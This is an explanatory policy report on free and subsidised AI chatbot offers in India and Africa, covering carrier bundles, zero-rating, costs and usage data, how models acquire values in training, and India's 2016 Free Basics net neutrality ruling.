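# Free AI Chatbots in Low-Income Countries and the Values They Carry

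## How free AI assistants reach users in poorer countries

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini are chatbots that answer questions, draft text and help with study or office work. Most of the well-known ones come from American companies, which offer a basic version free and charge a monthly fee for a better one. Since 2025, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity have waived that fee for large numbers of people in India, two of them with help from Indian phone carriers, and Google has announced free access for users in Africa. These offers give capable software to people who might never have paid for it. They also lead people to get everyday advice from a product whose behavior was shaped by a foreign company, with little involvement from their own countries.

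OpenAI says its free year of access benefits Indians. In a statement carried by TelecomTalk, the company called the offer a continuation of its "India-first commitment" and tied it to the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's programme to develop AI domestically. However, in the BBC's *Why tech giants are offering premium AI tools to millions of Indians*, market analyst Tarun Pathak of the research firm Counterpoint said that the companies want Indians "hooked" first and will charge them later. Both accounts can be true, since a student can get real help from a free product this year even if the company hopes to charge for it next year.

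Most of the evidence comes from India, which is not a low-income country. The World Bank classifies countries by national income per person, and its low-income group for the year to June 2026 covers countries with $1,135 a year or less, such as Malawi and Mozambique. India is a lower-middle-income country and South Africa an upper-middle-income one. "Global South" is a looser, political term for Africa, Latin America and most of Asia, and it includes all four countries. A finding about phone customers in Delhi may not hold in rural Malawi, where incomes, networks and languages differ.

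An assistant is the product a person opens, and a model is the trained system that produces its answers. One assistant can run on several models, and a user's plan determines which ones they get. According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?*, subscribers to Go, a cheap plan, get a reasoning mode that runs on a model named GPT-5.6 Luna, but do not get GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Who pays for the free access

Someone who uses a paid assistant on a phone pays the AI company for the subscription and the carrier for the data. A subsidy can remove either cost.

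From 4 November 2025, OpenAI let people in India claim twelve months of ChatGPT Go at no charge, whichever carrier they used. Sharma (2025), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Go Free for 12 Months in India Starts Today*, lists new users, people on the free plan and qualifying Go subscribers as eligible. All of them had to add a credit card or an account on UPI, India's instant bank-payment system, although OpenAI would take no subscription fee during the free year.

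The plan normally costs ₹399 a month (Kanchwala, *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*, 2026), or about $4.50. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025) mistakenly gives ₹399 as the price of a whole year. A Reuters story in Khaleej Times, *With freebies, OpenAI, Google vie for Indian users and training data* (2025), values the year at $54, which is correct only if the ₹399 is monthly.

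The closing date for sign-ups is harder to establish. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Offers Free One-Year ChatGPT Go Access in India Starting November 4* described a limited promotional window, and OpenAI's help page for Go now covers an ordinary paid plan with no free year. Each user's free year runs from the day they claimed it, so access ends on different dates for different users. The first free years ended on 4 November 2026, as Business Today's *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon* (2026) warned. After the free year, the plan renews at ₹399 a month unless the user cancels.

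In bundling, a mobile carrier includes a subscription to one company's assistant in its phone plans. Airtel, India's second-largest mobile network, gave its customers a year of Perplexity Pro, the paid version of an assistant built around web search. Perplexity charges $200 a year for it elsewhere. Reliance Jio, the largest network, began giving away eighteen months of Google AI Pro, the paid version of Gemini, in October 2025. Reuters described the offer as open to Jio's 500 million customers, but that figure is the whole customer base, not the number who qualified. By late October 2026, customers had to be over 18 and have an unlimited 5G plan costing ₹349 or more, according to Pratahkal's *Reliance Jio 18 महीने तक दे रहा Google Gemini Pro…* (2026), a report in Hindi.

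Jio closed the offer to new users between 29 October 2026, when Pratahkal described it as open, and 15 November, when Mathrubhumi's Malayalam report *ജിയോ റീചാർജിൽ വൻ മാറ്റം* (2026) said that subscriptions to the graphic-design tool Canva had replaced it. *Jio Discontinues Free Google AI Pro Subscription for New Users* (Chouhan, 2026) reports that customers who had already claimed Google AI Pro keep it for the full eighteen months if they stay on a qualifying plan. The first free periods should therefore end in about April 2027 and the last in about May 2028.

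The carrier benefits from that condition. Chouhan values the subscription at ₹35,100, or ₹1,950 a month. To keep it, a customer who recharges once a month must spend at least ₹6,282 with Jio over the eighteen months. Many would have spent that anyway, but the subscription gives them a reason not to switch networks or drop to a cheaper plan. The carrier also picks the assistant. Airtel gave its customers Perplexity, while Jio gave its customers Gemini and later offered new customers a design tool instead.

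Under zero-rating, a carrier does not count the traffic of a chosen app or website against the customer's data allowance, so a person can use it with no data left. Google announced an arrangement of this kind with Cassava Technologies, an African network and data-centre company, in November 2025. In *Partnering with Cassava Technologies to bring Gemini to millions across Africa*, Woodward (2025) wrote that "eligible users" would be able to use the Gemini app "without consuming any of their mobile data", and also announced a six-month free trial of Google AI Plus, a paid plan.

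Woodward, a Google vice-president, did not name a carrier or country. According to the announcement, Cassava is "working with" its partners to provide the access, which describes an intention more than a service. It is unclear which African carriers, if any, have switched on data-free Gemini, and until one publishes its terms, the offer is weak evidence that anyone in Africa has benefited.

Zero-rating also conflicts with net neutrality, the principle that carriers should treat all internet traffic alike. If a carrier charges for the data a rival assistant uses but not for the data Gemini uses, it makes Gemini cheaper to use. Indian regulators ruled against Facebook's Free Basics, a zero-rated selection of websites, on this ground in 2016. A bundle like Jio's doesn't change the price of data, so it does not breach the principle as directly, but it may steer customers towards one assistant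 just as strongly.

A public authority can also choose what to zero-rate. SAnews' *Wider access to government information through zero-rating of mobile content* (2026) reports that South Africa's communications regulator, ICASA, opened an online portal for applications in December 2026. Public benefit organisations and government departments with official web addresses may apply, but a commercial assistant fits neither category. ICASA's chairperson, Mothibi Ramusi, justified the scheme by saying that for many South Africans "the cost of connectivity remains a significant barrier", the same reason Google gives for its own scheme.

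Data prices probably explain why the Indian and African offers look so different. Khaleej Times reports that the average Indian uses 21 gigabytes a month at 9.2 cents per gigabyte, which comes to less than $2. Text chat uses very little of that data. The obstacle in India was the subscription fee, so companies waived it. Woodward named two obstacles in Africa, the cost of the tools and the fear of "running out of data", and the Cassava deal addresses both.

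| Offer | Who qualifies | Free period | List price | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Go (India) | New, free-plan and qualifying Go users with a card or UPI account | 12 months | ₹399 a month | First free years ended 4 November 2026; closing date for sign-ups unclear |
| Google AI Pro through Jio (India) | Jio customers over 18 on an unlimited 5G plan of ₹349 or more | 18 months | ₹35,100 for the whole period | Closed to new users by 15 November 2026; last free periods end about May 2028 |
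| Perplexity Pro through Airtel (India) | Airtel customers | 12 months | $200 a year | One year after each claim; closing date for new claims unclear |
| Data-free Gemini through Cassava's partners (Africa) | "Eligible users"; carriers and countries unnamed | No limit announced | No fee for the basic app | No end date announced |
| Google AI Plus trial, same partnership (Africa) | Terms not announced in detail | 6 months | Not in the announcement | Six months after each start, presumably |

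### Assistants that were free already

Meta put its assistant, Meta AI, inside WhatsApp, the messaging app that much of Africa and South Asia already uses every day, so it needed no promotion or deal with a carrier. When Meta took the assistant beyond the United States in April 2024, the first countries included Nigeria, Ghana, South Africa, Zambia and Malawi, and India followed in June. The assistant had therefore reached Malawi, one of the world's poorest countries, well before the Indian giveaways began. Users pay no fee and install nothing new, but they still need data and can't choose which company's assistant appears in the app.

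Ordinary free tiers have no end date either, and they have improved. In December 2025 Anees Hassan, a doctoral student in Hyderabad, told Reuters that the free ChatGPT plan "was not good enough" because it hit its chat limits too soon. When Go launched in India, it offered ten times the free plan's message limits, according to Kanchwala. OpenAI now gives both Free and Go users unlimited everyday text chats, subject to safeguards against abuse. The paid Go plan still allows more images, file uploads and data analysis, and has a longer memory.

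Losing Go after the free year matters much less to someone who only asks questions in text than it would have at the start, though a student who uploads lecture notes every day will notice the loss more. Any estimate of what the giveaway was worth therefore has to account for which features people used, and the list price is a poor guide to its value.

### How many people use them, and whom they miss

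The best public counts of daily users come from Sensor Tower, a market-research firm that compiled them for Reuters in December 2025. ChatGPT then had 73 million daily users in India, more than twice its number in the United States. Gemini had 17 million in India and 3 million in the United States. More than a third of Perplexity's daily users worldwide were in India, up from 7% a year earlier.

It is unclear how much of this use the free offers caused. ChatGPT's figure was up 607% on the year, which implies about 10 million daily users in December 2024. But that growth covers twelve months, and the free year of Go was only five or six weeks old when Sensor Tower took its count. The effect of the Jio offer is easier to judge because Sensor Tower measured Gemini's growth from the start of the offer. Gemini's daily users rose by 15%, or a little over 2 million people, which is small compared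 with Jio's 500 million customers. This increase leaves out people who already used Gemini every day and moved to the paid version, so it understates how many accepted the offer, but it suggests that the offer created few new daily users in its first weeks.

Daily counts may also overstate ChatGPT's lead. In November 2025, 46% of ChatGPT's monthly users in India opened the app on a given day, against 14% for Gemini. Dividing the December daily figures by those shares gives about 160 million monthly users for ChatGPT and 120 million for Gemini. These estimates are rough and combine data from slightly different weeks, but they suggest that many Indians have Gemini on their phones and seldom use it.

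Pathak told the BBC that even 5% of free users becoming subscribers would be a significant number. With ChatGPT's 73 million daily users, that would be about 3.7 million people, who would pay around $200 million a year at Go's Indian price. That potential revenue is an incentive to give the product away first.

India has about 1.4 billion people, over 900 million of them online, and 730 million smartphones. Some people own two phones and others share one, but several hundred million Indians have no smartphone and roughly 500 million have no internet. None of the offers reaches them. The offers' conditions also exclude some people who are online. Jio's offer was limited to adults on a plan that makes little sense without a 5G handset, so it missed schoolchildren and people on the cheapest recharges. OpenAI's required a card or a UPI account, which is easy to meet in an Indian city but harder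 for a villager who deals in cash. The people excluded were probably poorer than those who qualified, so the largest offers went to customers who were already fairly well connected.

The gap is wider in Africa, where the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecoms, estimated that well over half of people were still offline in 2024. Zero-rating helps people who can't afford much data, but only if they already have a phone and a signal. Woodward spoke of "millions" across the continent but gave no count of users.

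### Where a model's answers come from

Who decides how the assistant behaves depends on how a company builds the model. The company does this in several stages and controls all of them.

To build a chatbot's model, the company gathers an enormous quantity of writing, much of it from the web, and cuts it into tokens, which are pieces of text often shorter than a word. It then trains the model to predict the next token, repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve the predictions. The model learns grammar, facts and reasoning from the text, along with the assumptions of the people who wrote it. Suppose a young woman asks whether she should take a job in another city against her parents' wishes. If most of the advice in the training text comes from American websites, the model is more likely to answer that she should follow her own goals. English dominates the training text.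 For a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text or speech to train on, the training data contains fewer examples of the language and fewer of its speakers' views.

Next comes human feedback. A model fresh from the first stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so the company pays people to write good answers and to compare pairs of answers that the model has produced. From the comparisons it trains a second system, a reward model, that gives each answer a score r. In the usual form, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

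1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two answers have equal scores, raters are equally likely to pick either one. If answer A scores one point higher, about 73% of raters would pick it. The company then adjusts the main model so that its answers earn higher scores.

This step can suppress minority preferences. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a blunt answer and 30% a deferential one. The blunt answer will score about 0.85 points higher, and a model optimized hard enough for the score will give it nearly every time. Companies usually limit how far this adjustment can move the model, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. So it matters whom the company hires as raters and what it tells them a good answer looks like.

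Finally, some companies publish written rules for how their models should behave, for instance on politics, medical advice or dangerous requests. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, calls its rules a constitution. During training, people or other models grade answers against such rules. Many refusals, whether open or evasive, result from them. A company can also attach standing instructions to every conversation, so the same model may behave differently in different products or countries.

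Phone carriers take no part in this, even when the assistant comes with their plan. Users play a small, indirect part, because OpenAI may use their conversations to improve its models unless they opt out. If a few million people in India chat in a mixture of Hindi and English, later models could get better at that mixture. But users have no say in which conversations OpenAI uses or what it counts as an improvement.

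## The case for giving assistants away

Defenders of the free offers argue that removing subscription fees and data charges should do the most good where people have the worst alternatives. A teacher in a village school who wants a better way to explain fractions may have no library and no colleague who studied mathematics. An assistant can supply some of the expert help that is scarce in poor countries. Each extra answer costs the provider very little, but the fees and data charges keep poor people from using the assistant.

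AI companies and carriers present free assistants as an opportunity. Woodward described African students using Gemini at any hour "without ever watching a data meter" and getting help with scholarship forms and job applications. Hardy Pemhiwa, chief executive of Cassava Technologies, spoke in the company's announcement of making AI "more inclusive, accessible, and impactful". GSMA (2026), the trade association for mobile carriers, warned of a world split between AI "haves" and "have-nots". All of them have something to sell, unlike Daniel Björkegren, an economist at Columbia University, who makes the most developed version of the argument.

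### Cheap answers where help is scarce

In a post for the Center for Global Development, a think tank whose AI programme has OpenAI among its partners, Björkegren writes that the poorest people may get bad advice or fake medicines from health workers, and that their children may learn little in overcrowded schools. An assistant that is sometimes wrong could still be an improvement, even if it would be a poor substitute for a good doctor.

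*Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025) measures both the teacher shortage and the cost of an assistant in Sierra Leone, a low-income country. It reports 42 pupils for every primary teacher. Only 19% of the teachers surveyed had a bachelor's degree, and the median teacher had completed two training courses in three years. The study covered 469 teachers and head teachers who had free use of TheTeacher.AI, a WhatsApp chatbot that passed each question to an OpenAI model with instructions to use simple English and assume few classroom resources. The teachers sent 40,350 queries over 17 months, mostly asking for facts or explanations.

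The researchers then searched Google's Sierra Leonean site for a sample of the same questions and loaded the top results in a browser set up to imitate a cheap phone in Freetown. The average web page used 2,499 kilobytes of data, about 3,100 times as much as the average chatbot answer, which was 0.80 kilobytes of text. A teacher in Sierra Leone paid about $1.01 for a gigabyte of mobile data, enough for roughly 420 web pages or 1.3 million chatbot answers.

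Unlike a web page, an answer also needs computing power each time. At OpenAI's posted prices, a thousand answers cost $30.70 in 2022 and $0.30 in 2024, including data. A thousand web pages cost $2.41, so the assistant was 87% cheaper in 2024. The provider pays for the computing, which is almost all of the $0.30, and the teacher pays less than a tenth of a cent per thousand answers for the data.

The average teacher sent 8.4 queries a month, or about 100 a year. Answering a year's queries would cost about three cents at 2024 prices. *Are LLMs Useful in the Poorest Schools?* (Choi, Garrod and colleagues, 2023), which describes an early version of the chatbot, calculates that ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month would take 52% of Sierra Leone's monthly GDP per person. A company has to recover the cost of training its models, but it can do so from richer customers. Charging this teacher $20 a month would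 raise almost no money and would exclude someone who costs pennies a year to serve.

The data comparison is somewhat biased toward chatbots. Björkegren and colleagues counted all the network traffic needed to load a web page, but only the bytes of text in a chatbot answer, leaving out whatever WhatsApp adds to deliver it. Even if that overhead made each answer a hundred times larger, it would still use about a thirtieth of the data of a web page. The result holds for text but does not cover images, voice or video, which use much more data.

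To compare the quality of the chatbot's answers with that of web search results, the researchers asked 25 teachers, recruited online from around the world, to rate both without knowing the source. The teachers scored the chatbot more than a point higher on five-point scales for relevance and helpfulness. They reported inaccuracies in 10% of its answers and 31% of the web pages. But each teacher saw only one of the top five search results for a question, whereas someone searching the web can compare several, so the test probably makes search look worse than it is. Two of the researchers also hold shares in the company that built the chatbot.

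Teachers used the chatbot infrequently. The median teacher was active about one day a month, and by the seventeenth month only about a quarter were active. Still, 53% used it at least once every 30 days on average, while 25% of surveyed teachers said they used web search for teaching at least monthly. Of those surveyed, 40% had also lent their phones to colleagues who wanted to try the chatbot.

The worry about foreign values also applies to web search, because a Sierra Leonean teacher who gives up the assistant for the web will mostly read material written for people in other countries. Only 2.2% of the pages in the search results came from Sierra Leonean web addresses. The researchers classed 86% as American, but that figure is too high because they counted every .com address as American, including Byju's, an Indian tutoring company that was among the most common results.

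### What data charges do to poor users

Mobile data is expensive relative to income in the countries where the access argument should be strongest. In the UN-defined least developed countries, the median price of a standard monthly basket of mobile data is 6.1% of national income per person, according to the UN telecoms agency (ITU, 2026). The world median is 1.2%, and the international target is 2%.

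Those are averages, and poorer households pay a larger share of their income. ITU (2025) found that a five-gigabyte basket cost more than 10% of average monthly income in nine out of ten countries in the World Bank's low-income group. It cost the poorest 40% of earners in low-income and least developed countries about 20% of theirs. In Sierra Leone, GDP per person was about $509 in 2021, or $42 a month, so five gigabytes at $1.01 each would cost roughly 12% of that monthly figure.

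Many people ration their internet use because of the cost of data. In a 2022 survey of internet users in five African countries, which Björkegren and colleagues cite, 77% said something limited their use, and two-thirds of those named the cost of data. Caribou, a research and advisory firm, describes prepaid customers who "dip and sip", always mindful of their remaining balance.

The price of data is a weaker argument for zero-rating an assistant than it seems. A hundred text answers use about 80 kilobytes, which costs less than a hundredth of a cent in Sierra Leone. A teacher who already has a data bundle saves practically nothing when the carrier stops charging for those answers.

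Zero-rating matters more to people whose bundle has run out, because without it they could not ask a question at all. It also helps with voice, images and downloading the app, and it may reassure people who don't know how little data a text chat uses. Woodward's phrase, the fear of "running out of data", therefore describes the problem better than the price of an answer does. In some countries, carriers already include a basic version of WhatsApp free with a bundle, so an assistant that works inside WhatsApp may need no special arrangement there.

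People still have to buy a phone before they can use a free subscription or free data. According to ITWeb's *AI boom threatens smartphone affordability* (2026), the GSMA identifies handset prices as the biggest barrier to mobile internet use, and more than 90% of people who don't use mobile internet live in areas with coverage. TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens* reports that the median entry-level smartphone in sub-Saharan Africa cost $39 in 2024, or 26% of monthly GDP per person. The GSMA also says that AI data centres' demand for memory chips is pushing phone prices up, which makes phones harder to afford for the people being offered free AI software.

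At its list price, Jio's eighteen-month Google subscription was worth about ten of those phones. But an extra subscription costs Google far less than the list price, while every phone costs real money to make, which is why companies give away software instead of phones.

A partial subsidy may not be enough for the poorest. Another post from the Center for Global Development cites a study of electricity connections in which a 57% price cut raised demand by less than 25 percentage points. The post suggests that even a subsidised internet connection will probably cost more than many people can afford.

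### Assistants by text message

Björkegren proposes using the phones people already have. In the Center for Global Development's *SMS Charges May Be Inhibiting the Use of AI*, he estimates that about 1.7 billion phones have no active internet service and that roughly a billion people use them. Nearly all of these phones could reach an assistant by text message (SMS). A farmer would text a question to a number, a computer would pass it to a model, and the answer would come back as a text of up to 160 characters. The farmer would need no app, smartphone or data plan.

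The obstacle is the price carriers charge organisations for bulk texts. The lowest prices Björkegren could find in 2025 ranged from $0.08 per hundred messages in Ghana to $44.75 in Pakistan, and the price for the median phone without internet was $5.33. Running GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, would add only about $0.09 per hundred short replies. Message fees would therefore make up 98% of the cost of the service, or 99.9% with a smaller model.

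A single text is also very short. The average answer in the Sierra Leone study was 156 words long, which would fill five or six texts and cost about 30 cents to send at the median price. The table compares that with the costs measured in Sierra Leone.

| One thousand items | Delivery | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages over mobile data in Sierra Leone | $2.41 | Not counted |
| Assistant answers over mobile data in Sierra Leone | Less than $0.001 | $0.30 |
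| Answers of the same length by text, at the median SMS price | About $300 | $0.30 |

Björkegren argues that these fees are far above carriers' cost of delivering a text. Some governments cap what one network may charge another for delivering a message, usually at a level that covers costs and leaves a margin. The caps he found averaged $0.06 per hundred messages. By that measure, a carrier could deliver roughly ninety texts for the price it charges for one. The estimate is rough because he could find caps for only some countries and large senders may negotiate discounts, but the gap is too wide for these limitations to explain fully.

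High fees also stop local businesses from competing. Entrepreneurs told Björkegren that they had shelved plans for farming guidance and for advice to pregnant women because of the price of texts. Africell, a carrier, sells its own SMS chatbot in Angola and Sierra Leone at a special price, using a model it chose. Björkegren objects to such arrangements because they favour one service while everyone else pays the full rate. He wants regulators to lower the price for all senders and let customers choose. On this he disagrees with the carriers, whose free offers depend on picking one assistant.

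Cheaper texts could bring more spam, which he would handle by making it easy to unsubscribe and penalizing persistent senders. They would also do little for people who can't read. The Center for Global Development's *AI at the EU–AU Summit* reports that about one in three African adults lacks basic literacy, and recommends assistants that also work over ordinary phone calls. But speech recognition gets 30% to 50% of words wrong in languages such as Swahili and Tamil, compared with less than 5% in English. If the system mishears a question, the caller may get a confident answer to a different one.

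### The charge of self-interest

Defenders can support free assistants even if, as critics say, companies give them away to win customers who will pay later. A student who understands a chemistry problem has gained something whatever Google hoped to get in return, just as a patient benefits when a private clinic treats a fever for profit. Defenders can add that refusing an imperfect service may leave people with nothing.

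A commercial motive doesn't make a free assistant less helpful today, but it is evidence about what the company will do later. A company that expects to earn money from its free users has reason to raise prices, show them advertisements or keep their data, and each of these could reduce the original benefit.

The claim that people would otherwise have nothing is weak for most customers of the Indian offers, who could already use a free version of ChatGPT or Gemini. It is stronger for a school with few books and no internet, but even there a company's giveaway is not the only option. At three cents a teacher, a ministry or charity could buy a year of answers for 100,000 teachers for about $3,000. Staff and training would cost much more, and the model would still come from a company such as OpenAI. But the ministry or charity would decide what the service was for, rather than a carrier or an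 AI company's marketing department.

TheTeacher.AI, which now belongs to a non-profit organisation, is an example of that control. Its developers limited it to education and told it to ask about classroom resources before suggesting technology. A brochure from EducAid, the school network that trained some of the teachers, suggested asking the chatbot to "explain why corporal punishment will not help improve behaviour". TheTeacher.AI carries values too, but people who work in the country's schools had some part in choosing them.

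The access argument succeeds only if users end up better off. Trials that measure what people learn, earn or do about their health can show this, but low costs and high ratings cannot. The answers must also be good in the languages poor people speak. Sierra Leone was a favourable place to start because 95% of the surveyed teachers named English as a main language at home, and the researchers warn that answers are less useful in low-resource languages.

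People also have to be able to afford the later price. At ChatGPT Go's Indian price of about $4.50 a month, an average Sierra Leonean would pay more than a tenth of their income to keep the assistant. In a country that poor, the company would have to keep the service free or leave people with a basic version good enough for ordinary questions.

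## The net neutrality case and India's ban on Free Basics

In 2015, India had a national argument about free access to a small collection of websites chosen by a foreign company, which ended in a ban. The reasoning behind the ban applies much better to some of today's AI offers than to others.

### Internet.org and Airtel Zero

Facebook launched Internet.org in India in February 2015 with the carrier Reliance Communications, a separate company from Jio. Customers could use stripped-down versions of Facebook and a few dozen other services without paying for data, but they had to buy data for the rest of the web. In April, Airtel announced Airtel Zero, which would let app companies pay Airtel for the data their customers used. Start-ups quickly saw the danger that if a big retailer paid and a small one did not, the small one's app would cost poor customers more to use.

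The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) had opened a consultation in March on how to regulate internet apps. Volunteers who feared the end of net neutrality set up SaveTheInternet, a website that let people send TRAI a pre-written email. TRAI received more than a million emails within about a month. Flipkart, then India's largest online retailer, pulled out of talks to join Airtel Zero, and the travel site Cleartrip and the broadcaster NDTV left Internet.org.

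Facebook responded by opening its platform to outside developers who met its technical rules, and in September it renamed the service Free Basics. In December, TRAI asked whether carriers should be allowed to charge different prices for different content. In response, Facebook bought newspaper advertisements and billboards and prompted its Indian users to send TRAI a message supporting Free Basics. TRAI complained that Facebook was turning the consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll". In its final decision, TRAI noted that most individual comments had not addressed its questions.

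TRAI issued its rule on 8 February 2016. Facebook withdrew Free Basics from India three days later.

### What TRAI decided, and why

TRAI's *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016*, which does not mention Facebook, bars carriers from charging different tariffs for data depending on the content a customer sends or receives, including apps and services. Carriers also may not reach the same result through a deal with another company, for example by refunding the cost of visiting certain sites. The only exemption for particular content covers emergencies. A carrier that breaks the rule must withdraw the tariff if TRAI tells it to, and may have to pay ₹50,000 a day, up to ₹50 lakh (₹5 million), or about $56,000 at today's exchange rate. The fine is very small for a large carrier, so the power to cancel the tariff matters more.

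TRAI's main worry was that carriers would become gatekeepers. Most Indians were not yet online, and TRAI argued that if carriers decided which sites newcomers could use, only those sites would shape their knowledge and outlook. It treated a price difference as an indirect restriction on access, because people with little money will use the sites that are free. It also linked access to the constitutional right to free speech, which Indian courts have read as including a right to receive a range of views.

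Facebook and the carriers answered that people would try the free sites, see what the internet was good for and then pay for the rest. TRAI replied that people who stayed offline because they could not afford data would still be unable to afford it afterwards. That is a good reply but an incomplete one, since some people who could afford data may not know why they should buy it. TRAI itself described internet access as an "experience good", meaning one that people can judge only by using it. TRAI used this point to argue that printing the terms clearly would not protect newcomers, but it is also a reason to let them try the internet for free.

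The rule also protects small companies. A large website has more to offer a carrier than a start-up does, so it will get the better deal. A carrier with its own video or shopping service also has a reason to favour that service.

TRAI's technical argument is weaker. The regulator reasoned that a carrier at the edge of the internet depends on many other networks to deliver each piece of data, and so should not price that data by content. But carriers already charge customers for data that other networks helped to deliver, and the data takes the same route whether or not it is zero-rated.

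TRAI considered judging each offer separately, as the United States and the European Union did at the time. It decided against this for three reasons it took from the legal scholar Barbara van Schewick: companies would not know in advance what was legal, investigations would be slow and expensive, and the side with more money would have the advantage. The last reason seems particularly strong here, because a start-up with ten employees could not realistically fight Facebook and a national carrier over every new plan.

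Carriers may still give away data if customers can use it anywhere on the internet. Even on a cautious reading of Björkegren and colleagues' figures, ten megabytes would be enough for more than a hundred chatbot answers. A carrier can therefore help customers who have run out of data by giving them a small allowance, which they can use on Gemini, a rival chatbot or a health ministry's website.

The carriers had objected that nobody had shown any harm, and TRAI's case did rest mostly on prediction. But the harm that defenders of Free Basics predicted from a ban is also hard to find in the years that followed. In September 2016 Jio launched its network with months of free data for the whole internet, and other carriers had to cut their prices. The ban didn't cause this price war, which helped Indian internet users far more than a few dozen free sites could have.

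### What happened in other countries

Chile passed a net neutrality law in 2010, and in 2014, before India's ban, its telecoms regulator told carriers to stop offering free access to selected social media such as Facebook and WhatsApp. TRAI cited Chile and the Netherlands as countries that had banned such pricing outright.

Free Basics did well elsewhere, especially in Africa. In *Access Granted* (2020), the media scholar Toussaint Nothias argued that it spread quietly there because Facebook had learned from India and worked harder to win over civil society groups, and because African digital rights activists were busy with matters such as internet shutdowns and government censorship. If Nothias is right, the lack of protest is weak evidence that Africans approved of the scheme. The same caution applies to Google's deal with Cassava, which has caused no public fight comparable to India's.

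For *Free Basics in Real Life* (2017), Global Voices, an international network of writers and activists, had researchers try the service in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya, Mexico, Pakistan and the Philippines. They found poor coverage of local languages and much more material from American and British companies than from local ones. They also reported that Facebook could collect data on users' activity on the service. This was a product review by a handful of testers, so it is good evidence of what Free Basics contained but not of how it affected users.

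Critics often add that people on such schemes come to believe Facebook is the internet. The usual source is a 2015 report by the news site Quartz, which found that 65% of respondents in Nigeria and 61% in Indonesia agreed with the statement "Facebook is the internet", against 5% in the United States. But Quartz did not specifically survey Internet.org users, so its figures can't show that free access caused the belief. Some respondents may also have meant only that they spent their time online on Facebook.

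For defenders of zero-rating, the more important question is whether it brought new people online. *Beyond 'zero sum'* (Hoskins, 2019), which compares zero-rating in four countries, collects the available figures. Facebook claimed in 2015 that half of Free Basics users became full mobile internet subscribers. The Alliance for Affordable Internet, which campaigns for cheaper access, surveyed 1,000 users in each of eight countries, including India, Nigeria and Bangladesh. Only 12% had never been online before they used a zero-rated service. Research for the Mozilla Foundation in seven developing countries also cast doubt on the idea that zero-rating is an "on-ramp" to the internet.

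The two percentages measure different things. Facebook's describes what users did later, without a comparison group, so it includes people who would have bought data anyway. If most users were like those the Alliance surveyed, many of Facebook's new subscribers had used the internet before. Even so, at a rate of 12%, a scheme with 50 million users would have introduced 6 million people to the internet. Estimating the effect of zero-rating properly would require comparing similar places with and without it, which none of this work did.

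### The case for judging each market separately

Hoskins thinks India's rule was too blunt. He argues that zero-rating can seriously harm one country and help another, depending on how competitive the carriers are and how many people can't afford mobile internet. To show this, he examined every mobile internet plan sold by the main carriers in Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and South Africa in mid-2017. He counted both free and cheap bundles limited to a few apps.

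| Country, 2017 study | Prepaid plans with zero-rated content | Market concentration (HHI) | Largest carrier's share | Price of 1 GB, share of monthly income | Mobile broadband subscriptions per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 76% | 2,457 | 31% | 1.97% | 73 |
| Colombia | 100% | 3,737 | 49% | 1.45% | 47 |
| Mexico | 72% | 5,152 | 65% | 2.03% | 59 |
| South Africa | 33% | 3,205 | 35% | 2.48% | 40 |

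The concentration index, or HHI, is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. It is 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four companies with equal shares.

Hoskins's best case for zero-rating is South Africa. Data was expensive there, and relatively few people had mobile broadband. Cell C, which offered Free Basics, was the smallest of the three carriers he studied, and free access could help it compete with its larger rivals. The package included two local services, one for young job-seekers and one for literacy, although Facebook decided which services got in. In Brazil, data was fairly affordable and people used Wi-Fi a lot, so Hoskins saw no compelling need for zero-rating. He admits that his judgment leaves out the 56 million Brazilians without mobile internet, most of them probably poor.

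Mexico shows how hard the choice can be, because the people who most needed cheap access lived in the market where zero-rating would most entrench the leading carrier. The poorest households spent 6.2% of their income on a mobile subscription, so they had plenty to gain from free apps. But Telcel had 70% of mobile internet subscriptions, and it zero-rated its sister company's video service on two-thirds of its contract plans.

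Hoskins would rule out zero-rating in a highly concentrated market, exclusive deals, and offers from carriers owned by global groups, unless the carrier is the smallest. He would not let any carrier zero-rate its own content. He is more open to non-exclusive offers that support local or public-interest services. The effect of his concentration rule depends heavily on the threshold. He calls Colombia and South Africa "moderately concentrated", but American competition authorities at the time treated any market above 2,500 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index as highly concentrated. By that standard, only Brazil would pass, by a small margin.

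The study counts plans and market shares. It doesn't measure how many people came online or how many local companies failed, so it can't settle whether India lost more than it gained from the ban. It does give a regulator in a poorer country good reason to examine its own market before copying India. Hoskins prefers something like Colombia's programme of subsidised data and 4G handsets for people on welfare, with zero-rating as a stopgap where a government has no such programme.

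### Which AI offers the Indian rule covers

Data-free Gemini would clearly break India's rule, since apps count as content. In African countries without such a rule, the legality of the Cassava arrangement depends on each country's licence conditions and competition law. Under Hoskins's approach, it would also depend on which carrier made the offer, and Google has not said. The offer would be easy to defend if a struggling third carrier zero-rated several assistants, but not if a dominant carrier zero-rated only Gemini.

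OpenAI's free year of ChatGPT Go falls outside the rule because OpenAI is not a telecoms carrier and customers paid the same for data whether they used ChatGPT or something else. Under the rule, any company may waive its own subscription fee, regardless of its size or how foreign its product is.

Whether Jio's bundle breaks TRAI's rules is arguable. A challenger could cite TRAI's explanation that carriers may not use refunds "or other methods" to make some content cheaper to reach. Jio made one company's service cheaper by giving customers on its cheapest qualifying plan a Google subscription worth more than five times what they paid for the plan. TRAI's definition of a tariff also covers the conditions attached to a data plan, in addition to its price.

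The defence is that the rule concerns tariffs for data, which Jio did not change, and that Jio gave away a separate product. Indian carriers have also sold plans that include Netflix or Amazon Prime for years while the rule was in force. The defence seems to fit the rule's wording better, but TRAI's interpretation is final, and a future TRAI could read the rule more broadly.

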